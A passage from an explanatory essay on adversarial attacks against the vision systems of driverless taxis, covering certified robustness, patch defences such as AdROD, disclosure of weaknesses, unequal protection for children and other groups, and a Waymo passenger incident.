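*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < *R*.

The expression ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. To calculate it, one usually squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. An attacker can therefore stay within the same limit by changing one pixel a lot or many pixels slightly.

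Nobody can check every possible δ one by one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by adding noise. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the leading class wins at least a share *p*ₐ of the noisy copies and no other class wins more than *p*ᵦ. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

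*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under the bell curve into the point with that share to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Nine tenths lies to the left of a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. With two classes, the leading class keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the vote, where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a share. It stays in the lead as long as that share is above one half, which is true when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*ₐ).

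If the noise has strength 0.5, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% as the runner-up, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel by 64% of its full range, or a thousand pixels by 2% each, and the answer would still be "stop sign".

The system estimates the shares from a sample, so there is a small chance, which the user can set, that a certificate is wrong. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large public photo collection, the best model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ordinary pictures correctly, and its answer was both correct and certified for 49%. For a radius of 3.0, those figures were 44% and 12%.

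Even a valid certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer could have a certificate for every picture. An attacked picture can also have a certificate. If a sticker makes the classifier firmly read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a certificate for "speed limit" shows only that the error wasn't caused by a change smaller than the radius. It can't show that the attacker kept to small changes, and a taxi on the road has no clean copy of the picture for comparison. According to *MRCert* (2026), one family of methods that uses masks to guarantee the detection of patched pictures provides no guarantee once the system is in use.

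### Stickers, costumes and people in the road

Protection that holds only for pixel changes below a set limit covers very few stickers. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has about 50,000 pixels, and a sticker covering 2.4% of it replaces about 1,200 of them. If each of those pixels changes by half its range, the total change is 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17, which is 27 times the radius in the stop-sign example. The attacker has no reason to choose a fainter sticker, because the attack doesn't have to be invisible.

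Some certificates limit the area of the change instead. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser, the masking method, to photographs of 43 types of German road sign. The attacker may place one square patch with any content anywhere in the picture, covering at most 2.4% of the area. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the picture, the largest allowed patch would be about 12 centimetres across.

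With an ordinary classifier, the method certified only 4.8% of the test pictures, largely because a mask over the middle of a sign can hide the number or symbol that identifies it. After the researchers trained the classifier on masked pictures, the certified share rose to 60.0%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. An attack may or may not succeed on the other 40%. The proof does not cover a larger sticker or a second one, and the researchers tested only digital patches.

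A certified defence may also perform worse in practice than an uncertified one. The certificate guarantees a minimum level of performance against any attack within its limit, but that minimum may be low. Zheng and colleagues included two certified methods in their comparison, both of which need to fix the number and size of the patches in advance. Against a single patch, these methods scored 69 to 71 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds people, while the best uncertified methods scored 86 to 87.

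Other attacks don't involve altered pixels or patches. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. A self-driving car also has to cope with signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. When someone wears a costume, there is no original picture against which to measure the change. The man who trapped the taxi in San Francisco altered nothing, so even a perfect certificate for its detector would not have helped.

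Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but consider them useful. A model that cannot withstand faint changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, so engineers can use these limits in an early test. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not justify advertising a model that passes as safe.

Evidence of safety has to cover the whole vehicle, including how it behaves when its detector is wrong. A taxi that slows at every junction on its map might be safe even though a sticker fools its camera. Another with a certified detector might still hit someone because its planner misjudges a cyclist's speed.

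### AdROD and its two road tests

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for driving cameras against patches that hide real objects. For every picture, a small network uses random numbers to generate new variants of the detector, ten in the main version, so the attacker has no fixed target. Each variant receives the picture with its pixels shuffled inside small blocks, in an order that depends on the same random numbers. A patch that fools one variant is therefore unlikely to fool all ten. When the variants disagree strongly about a possible object, the system treats this as a sign of attack and keeps the object on its list. The researchers trained the system only on ordinary pictures, so it does not depend on examples of particular attacks.

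AdROD-I runs all the time. AdROD-II starts only when an object the camera was tracking suddenly disappears for three frames. This saves computation, but AdROD-II cannot help if a patch hides the object from the beginning.

The team compared AdROD-I with adversarial training on stop signs and with five existing defences:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail;
- LGS, which smooths areas of sharp contrast;
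- SAC, which finds and removes patches with a second network;
- Jedi, which looks for unusually disordered areas;
- ObjectSeeker, a certified method that runs the detector many times with different parts of the picture masked.

The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of four of the ten digital patch attacks. The last column shows the computing time per picture as a multiple of the undefended detector's.

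| Defence | Stop sign, ordinary patch | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person, rectangular patch | Person, square patch | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 58.7 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 68.2 | 36.0 | 67.4 | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| LGS | 49.0 | 41.4 | 56.3 | 29.8 | 1.1 |
| SAC | 70.1 | 37.5 | 63.5 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Jedi | 67.8 | 48.3 | 58.7 | 33.2 | Not measured |
| ObjectSeeker | 60.2 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 96.6 |
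| Adversarial training on stop signs | 15.3 | 9.3 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 1 |
| AdROD-I | 18.0 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 13.1 |

Adversarial training on stop signs cut the success rate of the ordinary sign patch from 70.1% to 15.3% and added no computing time. But for people, the rectangular patch's success rate barely fell, from 68.5% to 67.6%, and the square patch's rose from 58.7% to 64.6%. That rise is about 25 of 426 pictures and could be chance, but the training clearly did not protect people. A maker could truthfully announce that its training had cut successful attacks by more than three quarters, and a pedestrian would have no way of knowing that this applied only to signs.

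SAC, by contrast, works well against square patches on people but gives no protection for stop signs. AdROD-I's protection is much more even, and its accuracy score on ordinary pictures fell only from 56.2 to 54.1.

AdROD-I's main drawback is that it slows detection. On a small embedded computer, the undefended detector analysed 66.9 images a second and AdROD-I analysed 5.4. AdROD-I therefore took about 185 milliseconds per image, well over the 100-millisecond deadline that Wu and colleagues use to judge AdROD-II. A taxi at 40 km/h travels about two metres in 185 milliseconds. AdROD-II runs at almost full speed until it detects an attack, and then averages 13.9 images a second.

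The delay may not matter for a sign that is visible from far away. In simulated approaches to a patched stop sign at 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed no stops even when the researchers cut the rate to five pictures a second. There is much less time to react when a child runs out from between parked cars.

The researchers then tested the defence outdoors, driving a camera along a private road towards a stop sign with a printed patch, starting 20 metres away. The patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. In a vehicle security challenge, an outside party recorded a similar approach from a car moving at 20 km/h. The team had designed two patches for different picture resolutions. Without a defence, they succeeded in 71.9% and 75.9% of frames. AdROD-I lowered these rates to 21.9% and 31.0%, and AdROD-II lowered them to 34.4% and 34.5%.

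AdROD-I still prevented more than half of the failures, but its failure rate was roughly nine to twelve times as high as in the team's own outdoor test. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the camera in the challenge had a wide lens that made the sign look smaller, and other conditions changed. The 2.5% is also an average over the whole approach, including the first eight metres, where the patch did not fool even the undefended detector.

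Neither figure is the chance of running a stop sign, because the simulated car began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, so it could miss many frames and still stop. The test with the less favourable result was only partly independent, since outsiders recorded the pictures but Wu and colleagues designed both the patches and the defence.

### What a maker should tell the public

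Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which result would disprove a claim of protection. Makers should also state the threat model when they make such claims in public. People near the machine cannot check which attacks its maker prepared for, so the maker owes them at least an accurate account of those attacks.

The account should start with the threat model in plain words: who the attacker is, what they know, which objects the defence protects and which software version the claim covers. A journalist or city official can question "We trained the detector to recognise stop signs with patches on them", but they learn almost nothing from "Our vehicles use adversarial training".

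It should also include tests by outsiders, because people who have spent years on a defence are badly placed to look for its weaknesses. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose that auditors check a model's design, its robustness as part of the larger system, and whether the defence is sound. The auditors would try attacks meant to cause any error and attacks meant to cause a particular one, such as misreading a stop sign as a yield sign. If the maker pays for the audit, it should commit in advance to publishing the result, or the public will hear only about the audits that went well.

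The maker should list the gaps it knows about. For a taxi with AdROD-I, an adequate notice might read: "In a test recorded by outsiders, printed patches hid a stop sign from our camera in 22% to 31% of video frames with our defence and 72% to 76% without it. The defence is not built to stop images that make the car detect objects that are not there. It does not stop a person from blocking the car."

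Few passengers would read such a notice, and some would find it alarming. Its most important readers are the regulators, insurers and city officials who decide where the taxi may drive. They can't set sensible conditions if the claim leaves out the failures.

### When a partial defence invites too much trust

Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates will turn into security theatre, which looks like protection but provides little of it. Developers may become complacent, and customers who hear "guaranteed" may neglect other precautions. The researchers also consider the opposing view that any improvement makes a model more secure, even if not completely secure.

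Both views can be right. A partial defence lowers the risk if nothing else changes, but people may remove other safeguards because of it. Suppose a taxi's undefended detector misses 76% of patched stop signs, and a check against a map catches nine out of ten of those misses. The taxi then misses 7.6% of patched signs. The company installs a defence, believes a test showing that the detector now misses only 2.5%, and drops the map check to save money. If the detector's true miss rate is 31%, the taxi now misses about four times as many patched signs as before. With the map check still in place, it would have missed 3.1%.

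Trusting a partial defence does harm when someone overestimates it and gives up a more effective safeguard. The person who gives it up is often not the one who gets hurt. An operator may drop a check, or a regulator may allow higher speeds, and a pedestrian who never heard the claim of protection is then in more danger.

No one knows how often this happens. Cullen and colleagues argue that it is likely but do not measure it, and they call for research on how the wording of a guarantee affects its users. Even where the danger is real, it rarely justifies removing the defence, because the detector would again miss 76% of patched signs. It is better to correct the claim and keep the other safeguards until independent tests show that the vehicle no longer needs them.

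### Secrecy about weaknesses

A maker asked to list its gaps may reasonably object that attackers will read the list. When Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars, most stickers designed without access to the software failed, so ignorance does hold attackers back. If someone publishes a working sticker, people who could never have designed it can print it. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping even certificates from the public, because an attacker can use them to work out where to search.

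This conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defence should remain effective even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by using the system. An encryption key meets both conditions.

AdROD draws new random numbers for every picture. Wu and colleagues simulated attackers with increasing inside knowledge of the system, up to everything except those numbers. As that knowledge increased, the success rate of one stop-sign patch rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%.

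A blind spot in a driverless taxi's detector is a poor secret because the maker has to retrain and retest the detector to remove it, and a patient attacker can look for it by sticking patches on signs and watching how the taxis respond. A company that relies on nobody finding the blind spot is risking other people's safety.

The principle of designing a defence as if attackers know everything doesn't require anyone to publish a working attack. A maker can follow it and still keep the file for a successful attack sticker private. It is harder to decide how much to reveal about a weakness that already exists.

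Wang and colleagues did not name the four car models they tested. The stickers fooled one of the models, and its owners cannot learn this from the paper. Naming it would have let them pay closer attention to signs, but it would also have shown anyone which car the published attack fools. Nobody on board a driverless taxi can make up for the detector's mistake, so a public warning would help mainly by prompting the operator or regulator to act. A confidential report to them might achieve much of the same.

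Three robot makers had to respond to reports of this kind in 2026, all involving ordinary software flaws rather than patches. One of them, Universal Robots, makes arms that work beside people in factories. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* recounts how a researcher found a flaw that could give an intruder on the same network full control of an arm's controller. She coordinated the disclosure through CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and a national coordination centre. The company released a repaired version, advised customers to install it and explained which settings left them exposed. No attacks using the flaw were known at that point. Customers still had to install the repair themselves, and the workers beside the arms have no say in when that happens.

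The robot-mower company Yarbo handled its case less well. The researcher Andreas Makris discovered that thousands of its mowers shared an administrator password, according to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*. He could see the locations of more than 11,000 machines, and in a demonstration for The Verge he took control of a 200-pound mower outside a family home. Makris published his findings before Yarbo had fully fixed the flaws. The company then admitted them, closed some remote connections and gave each machine its own password. It kept its own remote access to customers' mowers but promised tighter controls and logging. The mowers are used in more than 30 countries, but people outside the United States mostly needed a VPN to read the company's statement.

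It is hard to blame Makris for publishing early. Yarbo's regular updates had been resetting mowers to the same weak password, so changing it did not protect an owner for long. An owner who knew about the flaw could at least disconnect the machine. But publishing early also meant that other people knew the mowers were easy to hijack before Yarbo had acted.

Owners of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot could not tell whether they were protected even after the company had responded to the discovery of security flaws. Olivier Laflamme showed in August that someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of the robot. Unitree paid him a $5,000 reward and released initial updates, according to Fakti's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”*. But SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly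 confirmed a fixed version of the robot's own software when the flaws became public.

The best policy is probably for the maker to promptly tell the people who can act that a weakness exists, what it could cause and how to reduce the danger. The maker can withhold the details needed for an attack until the weakness is repaired, but someone other than the maker should set the deadline, because a company that controls its own deadline can use secrecy to put off an expensive fix.

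Deadlines for repairing blind spots in perception are harder to set. A company can change a password in a day, but retraining a detector may create a new blind spot, and the deadline may pass without a repair. The operator can still lower speeds, avoid junctions where a missed sign would be dangerous, or take the vehicles off the road.

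## Unequal protection: when a defence guards some people better than others

A defence's overall success rate can obscure large differences in how well it protects different people. A detector that resists 60% of attacks meant to hide pedestrians might resist 60% for everyone, or 80% for adults and 40% for children. A *robustness disparity* is a difference in how well a system resists attack for different groups of people or kinds of object.

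### Two kinds of gap

Ordinary detection bias means that a detector misses some people more often than others when nobody is attacking. A system can have a robustness disparity without this bias. A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each answer, separated by decision boundaries. An attacker tries to push a picture across a boundary, which is easier when the picture lies close to one, even if the classifier currently gets it right.

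*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates unequal protection with two subgroups and a classifier that gets every item right. A small change can push 70% of one subgroup across the classifier's boundary, but only 30% of the other. A second classifier with a different boundary also gets every item right but exposes 30% of each subgroup, so a test without attacks could not tell the two classifiers apart.

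If *d*(*x*) is the distance from item *x* to the nearest boundary, the disparity for a group *P* and a change of size τ is

RB(*P*, τ) = | Pr(*d*(*x*) > τ for *x* in *P*) − Pr(*d*(*x*) > τ for *x* outside *P*) |

Both probabilities cover only items the classifier classifies correctly. In the example, the disparity is 40 percentage points for the first boundary and zero for the second.

Nobody can calculate *d*(*x*) directly for a large network. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the boundary cannot be further away than the change that crossed it. A randomized smoothing certificate gives a lower limit. Nanda and colleagues used both methods on networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. Faces labelled "black" tended to be easier to attack in every network, and faces labelled "Asian" tended to be harder. The researchers consider guessing age from a face a flawed task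 and used it only to show that such gaps exist. The networks had no special defence, so a gap can exist before a maker adds a defence.

### How a defence can widen the gap

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, applied adversarial training to a network that classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection with the same number of pictures in each of its ten classes. The table shows the error rates for four classes before and after this training. The last column applies the break-even formula for a defence, assuming that a failure under attack is no worse than an ordinary one.

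| Class | Errors without attack | Errors under attack | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% | 58% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% | 33% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% | 6% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% | 5% |

Before the defence, the model did equally badly on every class under attack. Adversarial training improved its accuracy under attack on every class, so the new gap between classes does not in itself mean that it became worse at recognising cats under attack. But accuracy on cats rose the least under attack and fell the most without an attack. The defence is worth having for cars once attackers alter 6% of pictures, but for cats only once they alter more than half.

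Xu and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a simple model where one class is more varied than the other. A version with a single measurement shows why. Suppose the two classes are equally common. The compact class clusters around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the varied class clusters around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. With no attacker, the boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34.

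An attacker who can shift every measurement by 1 in effect moves the clusters to −1 and 1. Many compact items now lie near the old boundary, so the boundary that gives the fewest errors moves away from them, to 0.24.

| Class | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 4.8% → 1.3% | 25.5% → 10.8% |
| Varied | 12.1% → 18.9% | 25.1% → 35.2% |

The defence reduces the average error rate under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it increases the error rate for the varied class, whether or not anyone attacks.

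### What it costs to help the weakest class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that networks of different designs tend to be weak on the same classes. They attribute this partly to some classes looking alike, as cats and dogs do. Their hardened network averaged 48.8% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on cats was more than 30 percentage points lower. They warn that an attacker can target the weak class, which would be especially dangerous if that class were "human".

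They then retrained the network, giving extra weight to errors in whichever classes were below average. Cats gained about 7 points under attack, but the average fell to 40.2%, so the other nine classes must have lost about ten points each on average.

Xu and colleagues designed a remedy that reduced accuracy much less. They found that giving more weight to a class's failures under attack during training reduced those failures but increased its ordinary errors, so they also trained the weak classes against larger attacks. Accuracy under attack rose from 17.3% to 30.5% in the weakest class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average, while average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. On photographs of house numbers, the same remedy improved all three measures. Protecting the weakest classes therefore does not have to make the stronger ones much less accurate.

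Newer methods address the same problem differently. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), one network learns from another's answers, and the method adjusts how definite those answers are for each class. *FERD* (2025) is designed to pass on robustness more evenly across classes without the original training data, which could help a company that buys a model from a supplier. Both methods act during training, so they do not measure how evenly a taxi already on a city's streets protects people.

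### An audit of 22 hardened models

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 22 finished models, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. For each picture, they subtracted the model's confidence in the strongest wrong answer from its confidence in the right one and multiplied the result by about 1.25. If the model was wrong, the picture scored zero. They treat this score as a lower limit on how much an attacker must change the picture to fool the model, and they averaged it for each class.

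Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs were the weakest in the other four. Two ImageNet models scored 0.000 on at least one class, but their average scores were well above zero, so a buyer who saw only the averages would have missed this.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to be less equal, but their evidence for this conflict between robustness and fairness depends on measuring inequality by the absolute gap between the best and worst class. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality that compares differences with the average. On that measure, the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores are the five most equal.

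A model with a small gap can also protect every class poorly. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap scored between 0.047 and 0.158 on its ten classes, and the one with the largest gap scored between 0.218 and 0.652. By this score, even the worst class in the unequal model is better protected than the best class in the equal one. But when other researchers attacked the two models, the more equal one was slightly more accurate, at 73.7% against 72.9%. The score depends on how confident a model's answers are, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be loose when that confidence is unreliable. A regulator should not choose between models on this score alone.

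### From photographs to people

Differences between image classes show that averages can hide large gaps in protection, but they do not by themselves show unfairness between people. Nobody is wronged when a network protects photographs of cats less well than photographs of cars. Even among pictures of people, some gaps are harmless on a road, because a taxi that mistakes a girl for a boy will still brake. Benz and colleagues found that, in a collection with a hundred classes, a network confused different kinds of people mostly with one another.

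A gap in protection matters morally when it changes who gets hurt. In simulations for *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020), a car under attack protected people in other vehicles much better than people on foot. Malicious software that altered the car's camera pictures succeeded in 84.1% of runs involving pedestrians and 31.7% of runs involving vehicles. The lidar could recognise vehicles from further away, so attacks involving them had to keep altering the pictures for longer.

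The choice of training examples can have a similar effect. In AdROD's tests, adversarial training on stop signs left pedestrians exposed. Wu and colleagues found that training on people gave much weaker protection for a stop sign.

### Whom detectors miss when nobody attacks

The evidence on ordinary detection bias is much better. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street photographs. Two annotators labelled people by apparent sex and age, leaving out anyone who was very small in the picture or largely hidden. The table shows the average share of people the detectors missed.

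| Group | Overall | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors missed children nearly twice as often as adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. It also persisted when the researchers reduced the number of adults, so the small number of children, 591 against 19,524 adults, does not explain it. Size probably explains part of it, because children take up less of the picture.

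Better detectors reduced the risk to children, but it remained much higher than the risk to adults. Faster RCNN, one of the best, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults, a fivefold difference. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had already found that all 24 of the leading methods at the time missed children more often than adults.

The difference between the sexes was not significant overall, but at night six of the eight detectors missed women and girls significantly more often. Skin tone made no significant difference on average, but that result comes from a single US collection, because the three European ones contained very few people with dark skin. A maker that tested only on those three could not have found a gap if there was one.

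Detection also varies with a pedestrian's posture and with which parts of the body are hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher than when that joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for upper-body joints and 4.7 for parts of the head. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people whose legs were apart or bent, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind.

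A defence that protects people less well when they are seen from the side is less clearly unfair than one that protects some groups less well, since everyone crosses roads side-on. It is still dangerous, because people in that position are often stepping into the vehicle's path. Parked cars also hide more of a short person, which could add to the risk for children.

When a defence protects adults better than children, the gap does not even out over a lifetime, even though every adult was once a child. A child who dies in a crash never gets the adult's better protection, and today's adults grew up before there were driverless cars, so they were not exposed to this risk as children.

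A maker could try to close the age gap by giving children more weight in training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that correcting a bias in this way can make the same group easier to attack. According to research it cites, such corrections can reduce the average distance between training examples and the decision boundary. The detector might then find more children in normal conditions but miss them more easily under attack. That research did not test pedestrian detectors, so a maker should check for the effect rather than abandon the correction.

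### The missing test

No published study appears to compare how well pedestrian detectors resist attack for people of different ages, sexes or skin tones. The studies of detection bias did not include attacks, and the studies of attacks did not compare groups of pedestrians. For facial recognition, *FIDA* (2026) reports that attack success varied somewhat between five racial groups.

Some pedestrians are clearly easier to hide than others. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, estimated from an unaltered picture how much work an attacker would need to make a detector miss someone. Suppose that the detector has confidence *s* in a person and reports anyone above a threshold *t*. The attacker changes the picture in the most damaging direction, and the logarithm of the confidence falls at a rate *b*. The person then disappears after a change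 of about

(log *s* − log *t*) / *b*

The full formula adds a correction because the rate can vary along the way. In one set of driving pictures, the ranking by this estimate agreed almost perfectly with the number of steps one attack needed (a correlation of 0.975). For another attack, the correlation was 0.607.

This suggests how detection bias could make a detector less robust for some people than for others. If the threshold is 0.25 and the detector has confidence 0.9 in an adult and 0.4 in a child, the change needed to hide the child is little more than a third as large as the change needed to hide the adult, assuming that *b* is the same for both. A study should measure whether real children differ from adults in this way.

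Such a study could reuse the photographs that Li and colleagues labelled, since the labels are published. It should count only people whom the detector finds without an attack. The average detector in Li and colleagues' study found about 330 of the 591 children, which is enough to estimate the attack's success rate for children to within about five percentage points and to reveal any large gap between children and adults.

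### Four standards of fair protection

Even with perfect measurements, a maker would have to decide which gaps are acceptable. Suppose two groups are the same size and the maker can choose among three designs. The table shows the percentage of attacks each design resists.

| Design | First group | Second group | Average if targets are random | Average if attackers pick the weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
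| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 58 | 52 | 55 | 52 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The **highest average** standard favours A if attackers choose at random and B if they always pick the weaker group. If a share *w* of attacks falls on the second group, A resists (80 − 40*w*)% of all attacks and B resists (58 − 6*w*)%, so B is better once *w* exceeds about 65%. The standard can never favour C, because every loss of protection lowers the average. Its weakness is that it treats a point of protection as equally valuable whoever receives it, so it may leave the second group at 40% to give the first group 80%.

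**Equal protection.** Xu and colleagues define an ideal in which the error rate under attack is about the same for every class. This ideal is appealing when the classes are groups of people, because pedestrians do not choose their group or which taxi approaches them. But strict equality favours C, which protects everyone less than either of the other designs. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. A change can increase equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off, and it is hard to see what is good about that.

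A defender of equality can answer that equality is one value among several. The audit by Shah and colleagues includes a score that combines equality with average protection. It takes the average and subtracts the gap between the best and worst protected groups, multiplied by a weight that they set at 0.5. With two groups, the score equals the protection of the less protected group, so B scores higher, with 52.

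With ten groups, however, the objection applies again at the same weight. Raising only the best-protected group by ten points raises the average by one point and the gap by ten, so the score falls by four. A maker could then improve its score by weakening that group's protection.

**Best protection for the worst off** is a standard that Shah and colleagues link to the philosopher John Rawls. It supports B and rules out C, since lowering protection never counts as an improvement in itself. However, it can require large losses for everyone else in return for a small gain for the worst off. A design that resists 53% of attacks for both groups would rank above one that resists 95% for one group and 52% for the other, although the first group would lose 42 percentage points and the second would gain only one. The retraining in which cats gained 7 points and nine other classes lost about ten points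 each would also pass.

Another standard is to require a minimum level of protection for everyone. If the minimum is 50%, only design B is acceptable. If it is 35%, both A and B are, and the maker can choose the one with the higher average. The standard allows extra protection for people above the minimum, so it usually avoids levelling down. A badly written rule could still cause levelling down if, for example, a city banned design A for missing the minimum but let the same taxis run with no defence. Both groups would then lose protection. To prevent this, meeting the minimum should be a condition for operating the taxi at all.

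These standards differ less than they seem to if attackers look for weak targets. When attackers always pick the weaker group, the average resistance is that group's resistance, so the highest average and the best protection for the worst off lead to the same choice. Xu, Wang and Lu's method shows that an attacker with full access to a model can tell in advance which people are easy to hide. Someone with a printed patch and no access to the model would probably have to find out by trial and error.

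Any standard also has to cover how well detectors work without an attack. Suppose that a patch hides half of the people the average detector would otherwise find, and works equally well on children and adults. There is no robustness disparity, but the detector now finds about 28% of children and 38% of adults. Children are still in more danger because the detector already missed more of them without the patch.

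For machines on public roads, the most defensible rule is probably to require a minimum level of protection for every group, both with and without attacks, and then choose the design with the highest average protection among those that pass. The tests should assume an attacker who picks the weakest group. The defence should also leave no group worse off than it would be without it, unless the maker can show a very strong reason. The defence in the two-cluster example fails this condition even though it improves the average. Somebody has to decide where the minimum lies, and the rule allows some inequality above it, but nobody has to give up protection merely to narrow the gap between groups.

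### Updates, older vehicles and darker streets

Protection can also vary with a vehicle's age. A defence as slow as AdROD-I may be practical only on newer hardware, so a maker might leave it out of older vehicles. Suppose new vehicles resist 80% of attacks and old ones 40%. In a district where one vehicle in ten is old, pedestrians are protected from 76% of attacks on average, compared with 48% where eight in ten are old. Attackers can often recognise an old model from the outside, and if they target only those vehicles, the figure is 40% in both districts.

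Strict equality would require the maker to withhold the update until every vehicle could run it, which would expose people near the new vehicles and help nobody. It is better to release the update at once and apply the minimum to the vehicles that cannot run it, for example by limiting their speed or keeping them off certain routes. Charging owners for the update raises a different problem, because an owner who declines to pay leaves pedestrians with less protection, and the pedestrians cannot buy it themselves.

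Street lighting also affects how well people are protected. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed far more people at night than by day. If poorer districts are more dimly lit, the same taxi will detect people there less reliably, even without an attacker. A city that sets one minimum standard for a whole fleet should therefore test the vehicles on its darkest streets, with children among the pedestrians.

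## Safeguards that move danger from one person to another

A safeguard *shifts danger* when it lowers one person's risk by raising someone else's. This differs from unequal protection, where a defence may protect adults better than children but still make both groups safer than they would be without it. Total risk may fall even when danger shifts, so a fleet's average figures can easily hide the shift.

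The safe stop is the clearest example. A taxi that stops whenever someone stands close to it will not run that person over. But if the person is hostile, the taxi cannot drive its passengers away. The driver behind may also hit the taxi if it stops suddenly, and it may block an ambulance if it stops in a junction.

Makers have good reasons to rely on the safe stop. In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov argue that detecting an attack is much easier than building a model that withstands it. They think the most practical defence is often to raise an alarm and then behave more cautiously, which for a car may mean coming safely to a halt. They add that some countries already require a basic safety program that slows an autonomous vehicle and stops it in its lane when the main software is confused.

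*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that companies also lean towards caution for commercial reasons, because a single fatal crash can damage their reputation, bring lawsuits and halt their business. An unnecessary stop seldom harms the company as much, even when it endangers someone else.

### Two attacks in San Francisco

Doug Fulop and two companions were going home in a Waymo in San Francisco one night in January 2026 when a man trapped them in the car. Griffith recounts that the man crossed the street in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and said he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot.

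The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Support staff refused to move the car while the man was beside it, and told the passengers they would be fine with the doors locked. Fulop did not think it was safe to get out and run. After about six minutes, some bystanders were cheering the man on. This distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived soon after, and their report supports Fulop's account.

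A Waymo spokesperson, Katherine Barna, called the incident very unfortunate but rare, and said support staff had stayed on the phone with the riders. Waymo often cites its safety record, which by its own figures is 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. Engadget reports a newer company figure of 94% for serious injuries, and an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that Waymo's taxis had about 65% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers.

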